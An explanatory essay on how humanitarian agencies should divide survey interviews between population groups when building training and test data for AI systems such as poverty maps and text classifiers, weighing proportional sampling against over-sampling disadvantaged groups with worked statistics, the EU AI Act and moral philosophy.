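# Equity-weighted and representative sampling of training data for humanitarian AI

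## Humanitarian AI systems, their data and the ways to choose a sample

Humanitarian organisations use machine learning to pick households for cash payments, map poverty and damaged buildings, sort reports of need, and answer questions from people in crisis. These systems learn patterns from examples, called training data, and apply them to new cases. Most humanitarian training data comes from people, such as survey answers or an analyst's reading of what aid workers wrote about a town. No agency can interview everybody, so someone has to decide how many people to sample from each part of the population, and that decision affects whom the system serves well.

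Planners can choose a sample in three ways. The first is to match the population, so that a group that makes up 5% of the country makes up 5% of the sample. The second is to give disadvantaged people more than their share, because they have the most to lose from a mistake. The third is to ignore group shares and conduct each interview where it would most improve the model.

### Four kinds of system

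Mobile operators keep records of calls, movements and transactions. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats such records as indirect signs of how people move, trade and keep in touch. The records do not measure poverty, so a team interviews some of the subscribers about what they consume or own, then fits a model that predicts the interview result, called the ground-truth label, from the phone record. The team can then run the model on every subscriber and offer aid to those with the lowest predictions. Governments in Togo and the Democratic Republic of Congo have used phone data to target cash payments, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026). Such a system can make exclusion errors, where a person who qualifies for aid gets none, and inclusion errors, where aid goes to a person who does not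 qualify. The operator's subscriber list also serves as the sampling frame, the list or map from which a team draws its sample. People without phones are missing from this list, so no choice of sample sizes can include them.

Satellite poverty maps use images instead of phone records. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) pairs 42,993 survey clusters in 34 African countries with one Landsat image each. A cluster is a village or neighbourhood where interviewers visited households, and its label is a score on an index of household wealth. Each image covers six by six kilometres, wide enough to allow for the error that the survey programme deliberately adds to published locations to protect respondents. *Geospatial Foundation Models to Enable Progress on Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) uses a similar collection of 2,079,036 households in 86,936 clusters across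 48 countries, or about 24 households per cluster. Satellite images can also be used to map damage. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, has worked with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore to automate damage assessment from public radar imagery, and aid workers had the maps soon after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar.

Other systems classify text. In the first days of a disaster, analysts read large numbers of reports and news articles and sort passages by topic, such as shelter, nutrition, displacement and people at risk. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Inclusive and Bias-aware Humanitarian Response Entry Classification* (Tamagnone, Fekih et al., 2023) presents a classifier for this work. It was trained on HumSet, a dataset of passages that humanitarian analysts had already selected and tagged, so its labels are analysts' judgements rather than household survey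 data.

The last kind is the language tool, such as the chatbots that agencies use to ask people about their needs and to tell them about services and legal rights, described in *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024). Newer chatbots use large language models trained on enormous collections of general text. Haas, a data-protection researcher at Maastricht University writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that this could cause harm in psychosocial support, where a chatbot may miss distress that a person expresses in a way its training text did not cover.

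### Where the labels come from

Most labels for poverty models come from surveys designed for other purposes. The main source is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a US-funded programme that ran more than 450 surveys in over 90 countries between 1984 and 2025. Its standard questionnaires covered topics such as child mortality, immunisation, contraception and water, and let a health ministry compare its national figures with a neighbour's or with its own from ten years earlier. Survey planners did not choose the sample sizes for training satellite models, but a team that downloads the data also takes on the survey's allocation (the fraction of the sample drawn from each part of the population).

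Borrowing makes sense because an annual DHS in a single country costs about $1.5 million to $2 million, according to figures that Tan and colleagues cite. But they also note that surveys are often sparsest where deprivation is worst. A survey that draws its sample from the last census will miss a camp set up since then. Labels also go out of date. In the 34-country wealth model, the only survey from Angola dates from 2011 and the only one from Chad from 2014, while the finished map uses imagery from 2024 to 2026.

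Text labels are also skewed, because they accumulate where analysts happened to be working. To measure bias, Tamagnone and colleagues extracted the English HumSet passages that named Syria or Venezuela and no other place, and found 2,055 for Syria and 294 for Venezuela. That ratio reflects analysts' past assignments, not need in the two countries, and a classifier trained on the data inherits the imbalance.

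### Three ways to divide 2,000 interviews

Suppose an agency can choose its own sample and can pay for 2,000 interviews. It works in a country where 80% of people live in settled communities, 15% live in remote rural areas and 5% are displaced. The sampling plan treats these groups (strata, in statistics) separately, and the percentages are their population shares. In this country, 30% of settled people are poor, as are 50% of remote rural people and 80% of displaced people. These figures are the groups' base rates, the fraction of each group that has the condition being predicted.

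| Group | Population share | Poverty rate | Representative sampling | Equal sampling | Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 80% | 30% | 1,600 | 667 | 1,231 |
| Remote rural | 15% | 50% | 300 | 667 | 462 |
| Displaced | 5% | 80% | 100 | 667 | 308 |

(Rounding pushes the last two columns to 2,001.)

Representative sampling gives each group its population share and picks people at random within each group. Equal sampling takes the same number from every group. Equity-weighted sampling is any allocation that deliberately gives disadvantaged groups more than their population share, as in the last column. A group's sampling multiplier is how many times more likely its members are to enter the sample than members of the baseline group, here settled people. Multiplying each population share by its multiplier gives 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 1.30. Settled people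 therefore receive 0.80/1.30 of the 2,000 interviews, or 1,231, and displaced people receive 0.20/1.30, or 308. A multiplier of 4 only roughly triples the displaced sample because the total is fixed and the remote rural group's share also increases.

A sampling multiplier is different from a priority weight, which is how much a decision-maker values better results for one group relative to the same improvement for another. If an agency holds that sparing one displaced household an exclusion error matters as much as sparing four settled households, it has set a priority weight of 4. The agency must still work out how many displaced households to interview to get the best results, and the multiplier could be 4, 10 or 1.

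The word "representative" needs defining, because people on both sides of this dispute can claim it. Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace its history in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, partly through the work of the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller. Kruskal and Mosteller found writers using it to mean a typical case, a miniature of the whole, the absence of any selective force, or coverage of every kind of member, and sometimes as little more than praise for the data. In politics it has meant standing for others since the seventeenth century, and one strand of political thought holds that a representative should also resemble the people represented.

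Statisticians have changed what they mean by "representative". Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, wanted an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1910 Arthur Bowley emphasized procedure, holding that everyone should have nearly the same chance of selection. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method rather than the sample. On his account, a representative method is one that supports sound estimates of the population, and Chasalow and Levy observe that such a method can produce a disproportionate sample. All three allocations in the table meet that standard, provided the agency picks people at random within groups and records their chances of selection. From here on, "representative" has the narrow sense given above and means an allocation that matches population shares, with random selection inside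 each group.

### Describing, training and testing

Agencies put samples to three uses, and the best design for one can be poor for another.

The oldest use of a sample is to describe a population. In the example, the true national poverty rate is 35.5%. The plain average of a representative sample matches this rate, apart from chance error. The equity-weighted sample gives a plain average of about 42% because it overrepresents displaced and remote people, and equal sampling gives 53%. To correct the estimate, each group is given a correction weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For the multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, the correction weights are 1.3 for settled people, 0.65 for remote rural people and 0.325 for displaced people, and applying them brings the estimate back to 35.5%.

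Training a model places different demands on a sample, because the model has to learn which features separate poor households from the rest, and those features may differ between a farming town and a camp. A representative sample contains 100 displaced households, of which about 20 are not poor. Those 20 are very few examples from which to learn how displaced households that are not poor appear in phone data. Whether 60 would be much better depends on the learning curve, which is the way performance on a group changes as training examples are added. If the curve for displaced households is still rising at 100, more interviews with them will help. If it has flattened, or if the model can learn nearly everything it needs about displaced households from data on settled ones, the agency should spend the money elsewhere.

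Test data are examples that the developers keep out of training and use to judge the finished model. If the agency sets aside a fifth of its interviews under representative sampling, the test data will include 20 displaced households, about 16 of them poor. Each of those 16 that the model misses adds about six percentage points to the measured exclusion error rate, which makes the rate too imprecise to tell a decent model from a bad one. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a model that got every displaced household wrong and every other household right would still score 95% on a proportional test sample. Haas warns that test data that lean towards the more visible populations create false confidence. Test samples can be this small in practice too, as only 13 of the 294 HumSet passages on Venezuela are in the test set.

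For many organisations the second and third uses are now narrower than they sound. Few of them build advanced models from scratch, as Haas notes. They take a large model that a company or university has already trained and adapt it by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Tamagnone and colleagues did this in stages. They started from XLM-RoBERTa, a general multilingual model, and continued its training on about two million humanitarian documents to produce a model they call HumBERT. Only then did they fine-tune it on the analysts' tags. The agency at the end of such a chain has no say over whose words went into the first stage, and for commercial models it often cannot find out. What it can choose is the data for fine-tuning and the data for testing. These sets may run to a few thousand examples or a few hundred, small enough for a handful of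 interviews per group to matter. (The extra documents for HumBERT were 82% English, 10% French and 8% Spanish. Arabic, the main language of the Syrian and Sudanese crises, had no place in that stage.)

### The supply of data in 2025 and 2026

This would matter less if interviews were plentiful, but they are becoming scarcer. A representative sample of 20,000 interviews would yield 1,000 displaced households, enough for both training and testing.

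WFP carried out 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. According to the Center for Global Development, only 18 WFP offices ran real-time monitoring in 2025, compared with 35 in 2022, and teams cut household survey rounds from two a year to one and used smaller samples. Other bodies repeat these figures, but they come from WFP, which has an interest in funding for surveys. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, co-wrote the Center's article. *When crises disappear from view*, an October 2026 article from the International Food Policy Research Institute that Bauer also co-wrote, describes coverage as still shrinking, including in Somalia and Nigeria.

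*The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, reports that 68% of crisis data is available and up to date across 22 operations, down from 74% a year earlier. It calls the fall marginal relative to the cuts. However, its measure counts whether a dataset exists, has enough coverage and arrives on schedule, so a survey with half its former sample can still count as available and up to date. More worrying, the UN refugee agency and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) each reported at the start of 2026 that they had lost around 40% of their data staff. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories selected for the main annual report on food crises had no usable data on acute food insecurity, and that the latest poverty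 survey is more than five years old in six out of ten low- and middle-income economies.

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) is a US government service that combines crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger up to nine months ahead. It was offline from January to June 2025. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 FEWS NET stopped updating Somalia and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its August outlook, and that the State Department then promised that reporting on all three would resume in September. On 26 November, Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) cited six people who said that more than half of the field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year. State Department officials say they do not intend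 to close the service.

The DHS, which supplies many training labels, survives in reduced form. The US government ended the programme in January 2025, which disrupted about 60 planned surveys. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in August, the Oxford researcher Abdel Ghany (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation has since given $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. The money keeps the archive open until June 2028 and pays to finish interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 countries. Nobody has secured funds beyond that. Teams that train models on satellite images can keep using the old surveys, but new labels will be scarce.

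Better models could perhaps partly make up for fewer interviews. WFP says that a system developed with Google Research forecasts household food consumption 30 days ahead with 95% accuracy, but it gave no breakdown by group alongside that figure. IFPRI and the World Bank both say that modelling cannot replace regular data from the ground.

Budget cuts force an agency to choose explicitly between sampling rules. If the example's budget shrank in proportion to WFP's, the 2,000 interviews would fall to about 1,455. Representative sampling would then reach 73 displaced households, about 15 of them not poor, before the agency set any aside for testing. To keep the original 100 displaced households, the agency would need a multiplier of 1.4 for displaced people, and the other two groups would lose 27 interviews between them.

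Agencies have mostly responded more crudely, by dropping places. WFP no longer monitors some areas that it considers less vulnerable. IOM covered all of Somalia in 2024 but expected to collect data in only four or five locations there in 2026. About half of the 14 large needs assessments that the research organisation REACH ran in 2025 were nationwide, and the rest concentrated on the worst-hit areas and on known gaps. Dropping places sends interviewers towards need, as equity-weighted sampling does, but it leaves people in the dropped districts with no chance of selection. Weights cannot correct for this because they only scale the answers collected. Dropping places also doesn't guarantee more interviews with the worst-off people in the remaining areas. Displaced people are harder to survey than their settled neighbours, and the Center for Global Development names them among the groups whose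 needs analysts are most likely to misread as samples shrink.

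## The case for matching the population

Agencies that respond to budget cuts by hand-picking districts are using a method that the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani tried in the 1920s. Gini and Galvani had to choose about 15% of the household sheets from Italy's 1921 census to keep for later research, because the rest were going to be destroyed. They picked 29 of 214 districts that together matched the national averages on seven characteristics, including the birth rate. The sample's averages for other characteristics often differed from the national ones, and the spread of values differed even more.

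In 1925 the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and hand-picked samples, according to statistician Ken Brewer's history of the subject. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used the Italian case to argue that only random selection deserved general use. Today's case for matching the population starts from that paper, although the paper supports random selection much more firmly than proportional shares.

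### Random selection

A statistician who draws people at random within each group can put an interval around an estimate and say how often such intervals will miss the true value, for instance one time in a hundred. This holds whatever the population looks like. Hand-picking offers no such guarantee, and Gini and Galvani's version worked only if what they wanted to measure had a straight-line relationship with the characteristics they had matched. Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, and the line was far from straight. An investigator can't check the assumption without a much larger survey, so Neyman attributed any success to intuition and luck.

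*Boundaries of Statistical Inference* (2020) compares sampling to buying apples from a grocer who may have put the best ones on top. It recommends mixing the container, which in a survey means using random numbers to give every unit on the list a known chance of selection. An agency that interviews only in the camps its staff can easily reach risks drawing conclusions that don't hold for the rest of the population.

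### Uses that nobody planned

Arthur Bowley had considered only samples that matched the sizes of the groups. Neyman dropped that restriction and worked out which allocation gives the most precise estimate from a fixed number of interviews:

n_g = n × N_g S_g / (the sum of N × S over all groups)

Here n is the total number of interviews, N_g is the size of group g, and S_g is the standard deviation within the group, which measures how much its members differ. If a fraction p of the group has a yes-or-no condition, S_g is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half. A group whose members are nearly all alike needs few interviews.

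In the example country, the best allocation of 2,000 interviews for estimating the national poverty rate is 1,588 settled, 325 remote rural and 87 displaced households. Displaced households get fewer than their proportional 100 because four in five of them are poor, so their poverty status varies less. If the agency later wants to know how many households lost a harvest, and the true figures are 10% of settled, 50% of remote rural and 2% of displaced households, the best allocation would have been 1,491, 466 and 43 interviews.

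A sample tuned to one question can therefore do worse than a proportional one on another question. When later questions are unknown, as they were for the Italian census sheets, Neyman considered proportional allocation "the best that one could advise in the most general case". Proportional allocation also loses little precision here, since the tuned and proportional samples both have a standard error of about 1.03 percentage points for the poverty rate.

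Humanitarian teams often reuse data, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys behind many satellite models. The planners of these surveys usually sample extra households from small regions so that each region gets a usable estimate, and they publish weights to correct for the imbalance. Reuse depends on random selection and a record of each household's chance of being selected. Sampling in proportion to the population makes reuse easier, because a later user who forgets the weights will still get roughly the right national answer. But it also leaves estimates for small groups imprecise. With 100 displaced households, an estimate of that group's poverty rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

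### The average error

The argument that bears most directly on AI concerns what training does. A developer adjusts a model until its average error on the training examples is as small as possible. If the examples match the population, that average estimates the error across the whole country:

average error = 0.80 × settled error + 0.15 × remote rural error + 0.05 × displaced error

With sampling multipliers of 1, 2 and 4, the three numbers become 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and training aims at a country that does not exist. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models with these error rates:

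| | Settled | Remote rural | Displaced | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 30% | 40% | 22.5% |
| Model B | 23% | 27% | 20% | 23.45% |

A proportional sample favours model A. On the equity-weighted sample, A has an average error of 25.4% and B has 23.5%, so the developer would pick B. For every 100,000 households, B makes 1,450 fewer mistakes than A about displaced and remote rural households and 2,400 more about settled ones. That is 950 more mistakes overall, some of which will deny aid to poor families in towns.

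The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, so an agency that gives displaced households a higher priority weight won't find it persuasive. It also assumes that the model can reduce one group's errors only by increasing another's. A flexible model with enough examples from each group may fit all of them well, and then the groups' shares of the training data matter much less. Neyman also made an exception for studies of how one variable changes with another, where deliberately selecting people across a wide range of values can improve precision. He thought such cases rare, but predicting consumption from phone records is very close to one.

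Defenders have a better argument about which population to match. Some demands for over-sampling are really complaints that a team matched the wrong one. *Representative Data*, from the A+ Alliance, which campaigns for gender equality in AI, defines representative data as reflecting everyone a system is meant to serve, rather than the people who are easiest to measure. IDinsight, which sells survey and data-science services, likewise asks in its brochure *Humanizing Artificial Intelligence* for data that represent the people a programme serves, and warns that a model trained in three Indian states may fail in a fourth. If the example agency's cash programme is open only to remote rural and displaced people, the population to match is 75% remote rural and 25% displaced. A proportional sample of 2,000 would then include 500 displaced households, more than the 308 that the multiplier of 4 produced.

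### Ranking groups

Proportional allocation also spares an agency from declaring that one group matters more than another. Anyone with the census tables can check whether a sample follows population shares, but no comparable standard exists for checking a multiplier of 4. A minister who wants more attention for a loyal province could cite some hardship there to justify raising it to 6. This argument is weaker where population figures are as easy to manipulate as multipliers. Lebanon, for example, has held no census since 1932, largely because a new count could upset the division of power among its religious communities. In such a country, proportional sampling would lead people to dispute the population counts instead of the multipliers. Proportional sampling also still requires someone to decide which groups to list separately.

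Extra attention can also harm a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes police who stop people with an immigrant background more often than others. Those people are then over-represented in police records, and a model trained on the records learns that they are more likely to commit crimes. An aid agency could make the same mistake by auditing camps more often than towns and then training a fraud detector on the number of cases found. However, police records are less comparable to household surveys than they seem, because they record offences but not how hard anyone searched for them, whereas a well-run survey records every group's chance of selection and includes the answers of people who are not poor.

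### An equal chance of being counted

Proportional sampling also has moral appeal, because every household has the same chance of an interview, whoever its members are. If the example country has two million households, that chance is 1 in 1,000. In his 1990 paper *Fairness*, the philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, Broome argues, a lottery partly satisfies every claim by giving each person an equal chance.

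Broome's theory supports equal chances for people with equal claims but allows unequal chances when claims differ, so it does not lead directly to proportional sampling. Many humanitarians would say that claims do differ, since the principle of impartiality ties aid to need. It is also odd to have a claim to an interview, which takes up an afternoon and usually brings the household nothing. People can reasonably claim that the system should judge their case properly, which depends far more on how many people like them were interviewed than on whether they were interviewed themselves. Under proportional sampling, the model learns about settled households from 1,600 examples and about displaced households from only 100, even though every household had the same chance of being interviewed.

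Giving everyone an equal chance of selection shows equal concern for them only if the model works about equally well for every group, or if nobody could improve it for the groups it serves worst. Equal chances also prevent favouritism in choosing whom to interview, which is valuable, but an agency can prevent it just as well by drawing at random within each group, whatever share of the sample each group gets.

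### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The nearest thing to an official standard is Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the data behind systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible, in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the people or groups on whom the system will be used. (The Commission's own summary, which is not binding, shortens this to "representative".)

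Article 10 supports matching the data to the people a system will judge, but it does not mention population shares. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps against them and identify gaps in the data, and they may combine several datasets to meet the standard. Over-sampling displaced households could satisfy these duties where a proportional sample, with 20 such households in its test data, might fall short. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu links data quality to preventing discrimination, which also suggests that the standard is not purely about proportions.

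Nobody has yet officially defined how much is "sufficient". The European Commission asked two European standards bodies for detailed specifications by August 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the work as still under way.

The duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

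Even then, much humanitarian AI will fall outside Article 10. The list of high-risk uses at artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, but only when public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them. A model that selects households for a government's cash payments resembles that description, but one that a charity uses to distribute its own donations fits it poorly. In its examples, the European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services as high-risk, but not systems that forecast disasters. Poverty maps and tools that sort reports by topic have no obvious place on the list.

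Geography narrows the Act's reach further, though less than many agencies might expect. The Act covers organisations based in the EU that use AI, as well as those outside it whose systems produce results used there, according to *Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provisions. On that wording, a Paris charity that runs a targeting model in Chad is within the Act's general scope. *Objectives, target group and application timeline*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, instead treats the EU market and effects on people in the EU as decisive.

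The Act has no general exemption for humanitarian work. It exempts international organisations only for cooperation on law enforcement and justice, and it covers military systems later used for humanitarian purposes. But UN agencies have legal immunities under separate treaties, so a national regulator would have trouble enforcing Article 10 against the World Food Programme, even though it is based in Rome.

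### People missing from the list

The main objection to proportional sampling is that the proportions usually come from an incomplete list. *Sample survey theory and methods* recounts that Bowley had already stressed the need for a complete sampling frame. Roy Carr-Hill's *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress* (2013) argues that household surveys in poor countries exclude homeless people, nomads and people in institutions by design, and in practice also miss many residents of slums and dangerous areas. Undocumented migrants also have reasons to avoid interviewers.

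Suppose that three in five displaced people in the example country live in camps that the census missed. Displaced people then make up about 2% of the sampling frame, and a "proportional" sample of 2,000 includes 41 of them. The agency would report in good faith that the sample was representative, but its model's training data would include no households from the camps.

Defenders reply that the agency should repair the list and keep the proportions, because multiplying the 41 would only produce more interviews with displaced people outside the camps. Official statisticians also support wider coverage. International recommendations that the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in 2018 encourage countries to include refugees in their national surveys. Surveys can also reach people without addresses. In Ethiopia's Afar region, Kristen Himelein and colleagues drew random points on a map and looked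 for herders within a circle around each point.

The 2017–18 round of the World Bank's Somali High Frequency Survey used a repaired sampling frame that covered settlements for displaced people and reached nomads through lists of water points. The team interviewed 6,092 households, of which 468 were in those settlements and 507 were nomadic. The UN Population Fund had estimated in 2014 that nomads made up about 26% of Somalis and displaced people about 9%. Matching the population would have raised the number of nomadic households to roughly 1,580, about three times as many as the team interviewed. Weights can correct the national poverty estimate, but a model trained on the raw data would learn mostly from towns, where about two-thirds of the interviews took place.

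A sample is harder to repair when the list it was drawn from is unreliable. Survey teams increasingly replace old censuses with population maps that models estimate from satellite images. When IDinsight counted the residents of small map squares in the Indian state of Telangana, early results differed significantly from the maps' predictions. There may be no credible count of undocumented people at all, and without one an agency cannot match their share of the population.

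## The case for over-sampling disadvantaged groups

An agency can measure a group well without knowing its size, provided it interviews enough members picked at random. This statistical argument for over-sampling is hard to dispute, but it applies to any small group, rich or poor. To justify putting disadvantaged people first, an agency also needs an ethical argument, and the available ethical arguments do not all favour the same people.

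### Numbers, not shares

If an agency draws a simple random sample of n households from a group, the 95% margin of error for a yes-or-no question is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the fraction of the group for whom the answer is yes. The size of the group does not appear in the formula, and it matters only when the team interviews a large part of the group. WFP's *Sampling Guidance on Household Food Security Assessment* (2025) gives the example of a camp in Juba, South Sudan, where a survey needs 355 of the 4,500 households. That sample has a margin of about five percentage points. In a population of 4.5 million households, the same margin would take about 385 interviews.

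When analysts have no earlier estimate of p, WFP tells them to assume 50%, which gives the widest margin. On that assumption, the three ways of dividing 2,000 interviews in the example country give these margins, in percentage points:

| Group | Representative sampling | Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 2.5 (1,600 interviews) | 2.8 (1,231) | 3.8 (667) |
| Remote rural | 5.7 (300) | 4.6 (462) | 3.8 (667) |
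| Displaced | 9.8 (100) | 5.6 (308) | 3.8 (667) |

(The margin of about eight points given earlier for displaced people was for poverty, which affects 80% of them.)

Using the multipliers instead of representative sampling means 369 fewer interviews with settled people, which widens their margin of error by about a third of a percentage point. The margin for displaced people narrows by more than four points. To get the same precision for displaced people with representative sampling, the agency would need 6,160 interviews in total.

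These figures optimistically assume simple random sampling within each group. Interviewers usually visit clusters of neighbouring households to save on travel, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview adds less information. The UN Statistics Division notes that virtually all household surveys use complex designs like this. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. With a design effect of 2, every margin in the table would be about 1.4 times as wide, and the margin for displaced people would be 13.9 points under representative sampling and 5.4 under equal sampling. The ranking of the three allocations would stay the same unless one group lived in much more uniform clusters than the others, as people in a camp might.

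Survey agencies accept that small groups may need extra sampling. WFP lists poor coverage of small subgroups among the limitations of simple random sampling, and WHO's *Annex 8. Complex sampling design characteristics of household surveys* describes over-sampling as potentially critical for studying inequality among smaller groups. UNHCR (2023), the UN refugee agency, warns that representativeness "does not guarantee inclusiveness" and recommends sampling subgroups separately when each needs a precise estimate.

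The same arithmetic applies to testing a model. With a fifth of the interviews set aside, the multipliers would put about 49 poor displaced households in the test data instead of 16. If the model's true exclusion rate for these households were a quarter, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points with 16 households and 12 with 49. A 12-point margin is still wide, but it is enough to distinguish a model that misses a quarter of poor displaced households from one that misses half. The formula does not measure whether training on 308 displaced households instead of 100 produces a better model.

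### Small groups and disadvantaged groups

The two small groups in the example country happen to be the poorest, but small groups aren't always poor. In a country where 70% of people were poor farmers and 5% were well-paid officials, the formula would over-sample the officials.

An agency could call a group disadvantaged because its members have the greatest need, because earlier data left them out, or because the current model makes the most mistakes about them. There are clear cases where these grounds lead to different groups, although many people expect them to coincide. World Vision's *In the Race for Achieving Aid Efficiency with AI* argues that the children AI systems are most likely to overlook are often those most in need of protection, such as children who lack identity documents, have been separated from their families or live in informal settlements. That is plausible, but the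 article gives no figures.

The group with the highest poverty rate may not contain the most poor people. In the example, displaced people have the highest poverty rate, at 80%, but poor displaced households make up only 4% of the country, while poor settled households make up 24%. An agency that wants to reach as many poor people as possible would therefore work mostly in the towns.

Past exclusion is easier to document. Ethiopia's national household survey, like most national poverty surveys, leaves out refugees and internally displaced people, according to the World Bank's *Socio-Economic Survey of Refugees in Ethiopia (SESRE) Survey Design and Methodology*. The Bank's separate refugee survey used largely the same questionnaire and methods so that analysts could compare refugees with their Ethiopian neighbours. The people excluded from the national survey are probably also in need.

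In medical data, sampling by past exclusion may set different priorities from sampling by need. Wang, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science*, counted participants in studies of links between genes and disease. People of European ancestry made up 87% of participants but 9% of the world's population. People of African ancestry made up 1.1% of participants and 15.5% of the population, and people of South Asian and other Asian ancestry made up 0.4% of participants and 33.8% of the population. Relative to population, this Asian category was about six times more under-represented than people of African ancestry. An agency that allocated samples by past exclusion would therefore give it much higher priority, regardless of the two groups' relative need.

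A crude model that predicts the more common outcome for each household's group illustrates how the third ground diverges. It labels every displaced household poor, which is wrong for 20% of them, and every settled household not poor, which is wrong for 30%. Half of remote rural households are poor, so the model can do no better than chance and is wrong for 50%. The neediest group has the lowest error rate, and the remote rural group has the highest. If the agency looks only at exclusion errors, settled households fare worst, because the model misses every poor household among them.

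An agency that wants to prioritise the worst-served group must first find out which group that is, and a proportional test sample may be too small to show this. So the agency may need to over-sample several groups for testing before it knows which one needs extra interviews for training. The worst-served group can then change each time the developers retrain the model.

### What priority requires

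The most developed account of why need should count is the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. Parfit starts from a case devised by Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child treatment, and moving to a suburb would let the healthy child flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb gives the larger total, 34 against 30, but Nagel thinks helping the disabled child is more urgent.

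Parfit separates two reasons for agreeing with Nagel. An egalitarian objects to the gap between the children. Someone who holds what Parfit calls the Priority View objects to the disabled child's low level of well-being, and would care just as much if the other child did not exist. Parfit compares this to altitude: people high on a mountain struggle to breathe in the thin air whether or not anyone else is lower down. On the Priority View, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", even when they are harder to help. Parfit does not specify how much more. In Nagel's case, the parent should choose the city only if a unit of benefit to the disabled child counts more than five times as much as a unit to the other.

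In the last section's comparison, choosing model B over model A meant 2,400 more mistakes about settled households and 1,450 fewer about the two poorer groups. An agency prefers B if it counts a mistake about the poorer groups at least 1.7 times as heavily as one about settled households. Many aid workers would accept that weight, which is modest by the standard of Nagel's case.

However, Parfit's Priority View applies to individuals rather than groups. A settled household with nothing to eat is no better off than a displaced household with nothing to eat, but model B may deny the settled household aid. Group membership is only a rough guide to hardship when 30% of settled households are poor and 20% of displaced ones are not. The Priority View supports treating the failure to aid a poor household as worse than paying one that did not need aid. It supports extra weight for displaced people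 as a group only if they are worse off than equally poor settled people in other ways, for instance because they have no relatives nearby or no right to work.

"Worse off" can also refer to a person's present circumstances or whole life. A shopkeeper who fled last month may be destitute today after decades of comfort, while a farmer in a remote village has always been poor. An agency might put the shopkeeper first if it judges by present hardship, but it would put the farmer first if it judges by whole lives. Present hardship seems the natural measure for emergency aid, but many training labels, such as indexes of household assets, measure conditions that change more slowly.

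Buchak's *Relative Priority* defends an alternative to Parfit's view, on which people's interests weigh more because they are worse off than others, even though inequality is not bad in itself. The two views differ in practice when an agency works in several countries. On Parfit's view, a household living on a dollar a day has the same priority in Chad and in Lebanon. If the agency applied Buchak's view country by country, the household's priority would depend on how well off other people in its country were.

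John Rawls is the usual source for a stricter rule. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The general rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is best. Applied to error rates, maximin ranks model B above model A, because the highest error rate for any group is 27% under B and 40% under A. But it would also rank a model C with an error rate of 26% for everyone above B. Compared with B, model C would improve results for remote rural people by one point, worsen them by six points for displaced people and three for settled people, and produce 2,550 more mistakes per 100,000 households. Maximin gives no weight to those losses. If the agency instead takes "worst off" to mean the poorest group, it will choose B, which has the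 lowest error rate for displaced people. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and about goods such as income and opportunity, so his argument gives little support to either application.

A guaranteed minimum sample for each group is less demanding. The agency decides how precise each group's estimate should be, interviews enough people in each group to reach that precision, and distributes the remaining interviews however it likes. WFP's guidance gives the example of 380 households per unit of analysis, which yields a margin of error of five percentage points under simple random sampling. In Iraq, the World Bank planned 200 interviews with returning displaced people in each of three areas, which it calculated would be enough to detect changes of ten percentage points or more.

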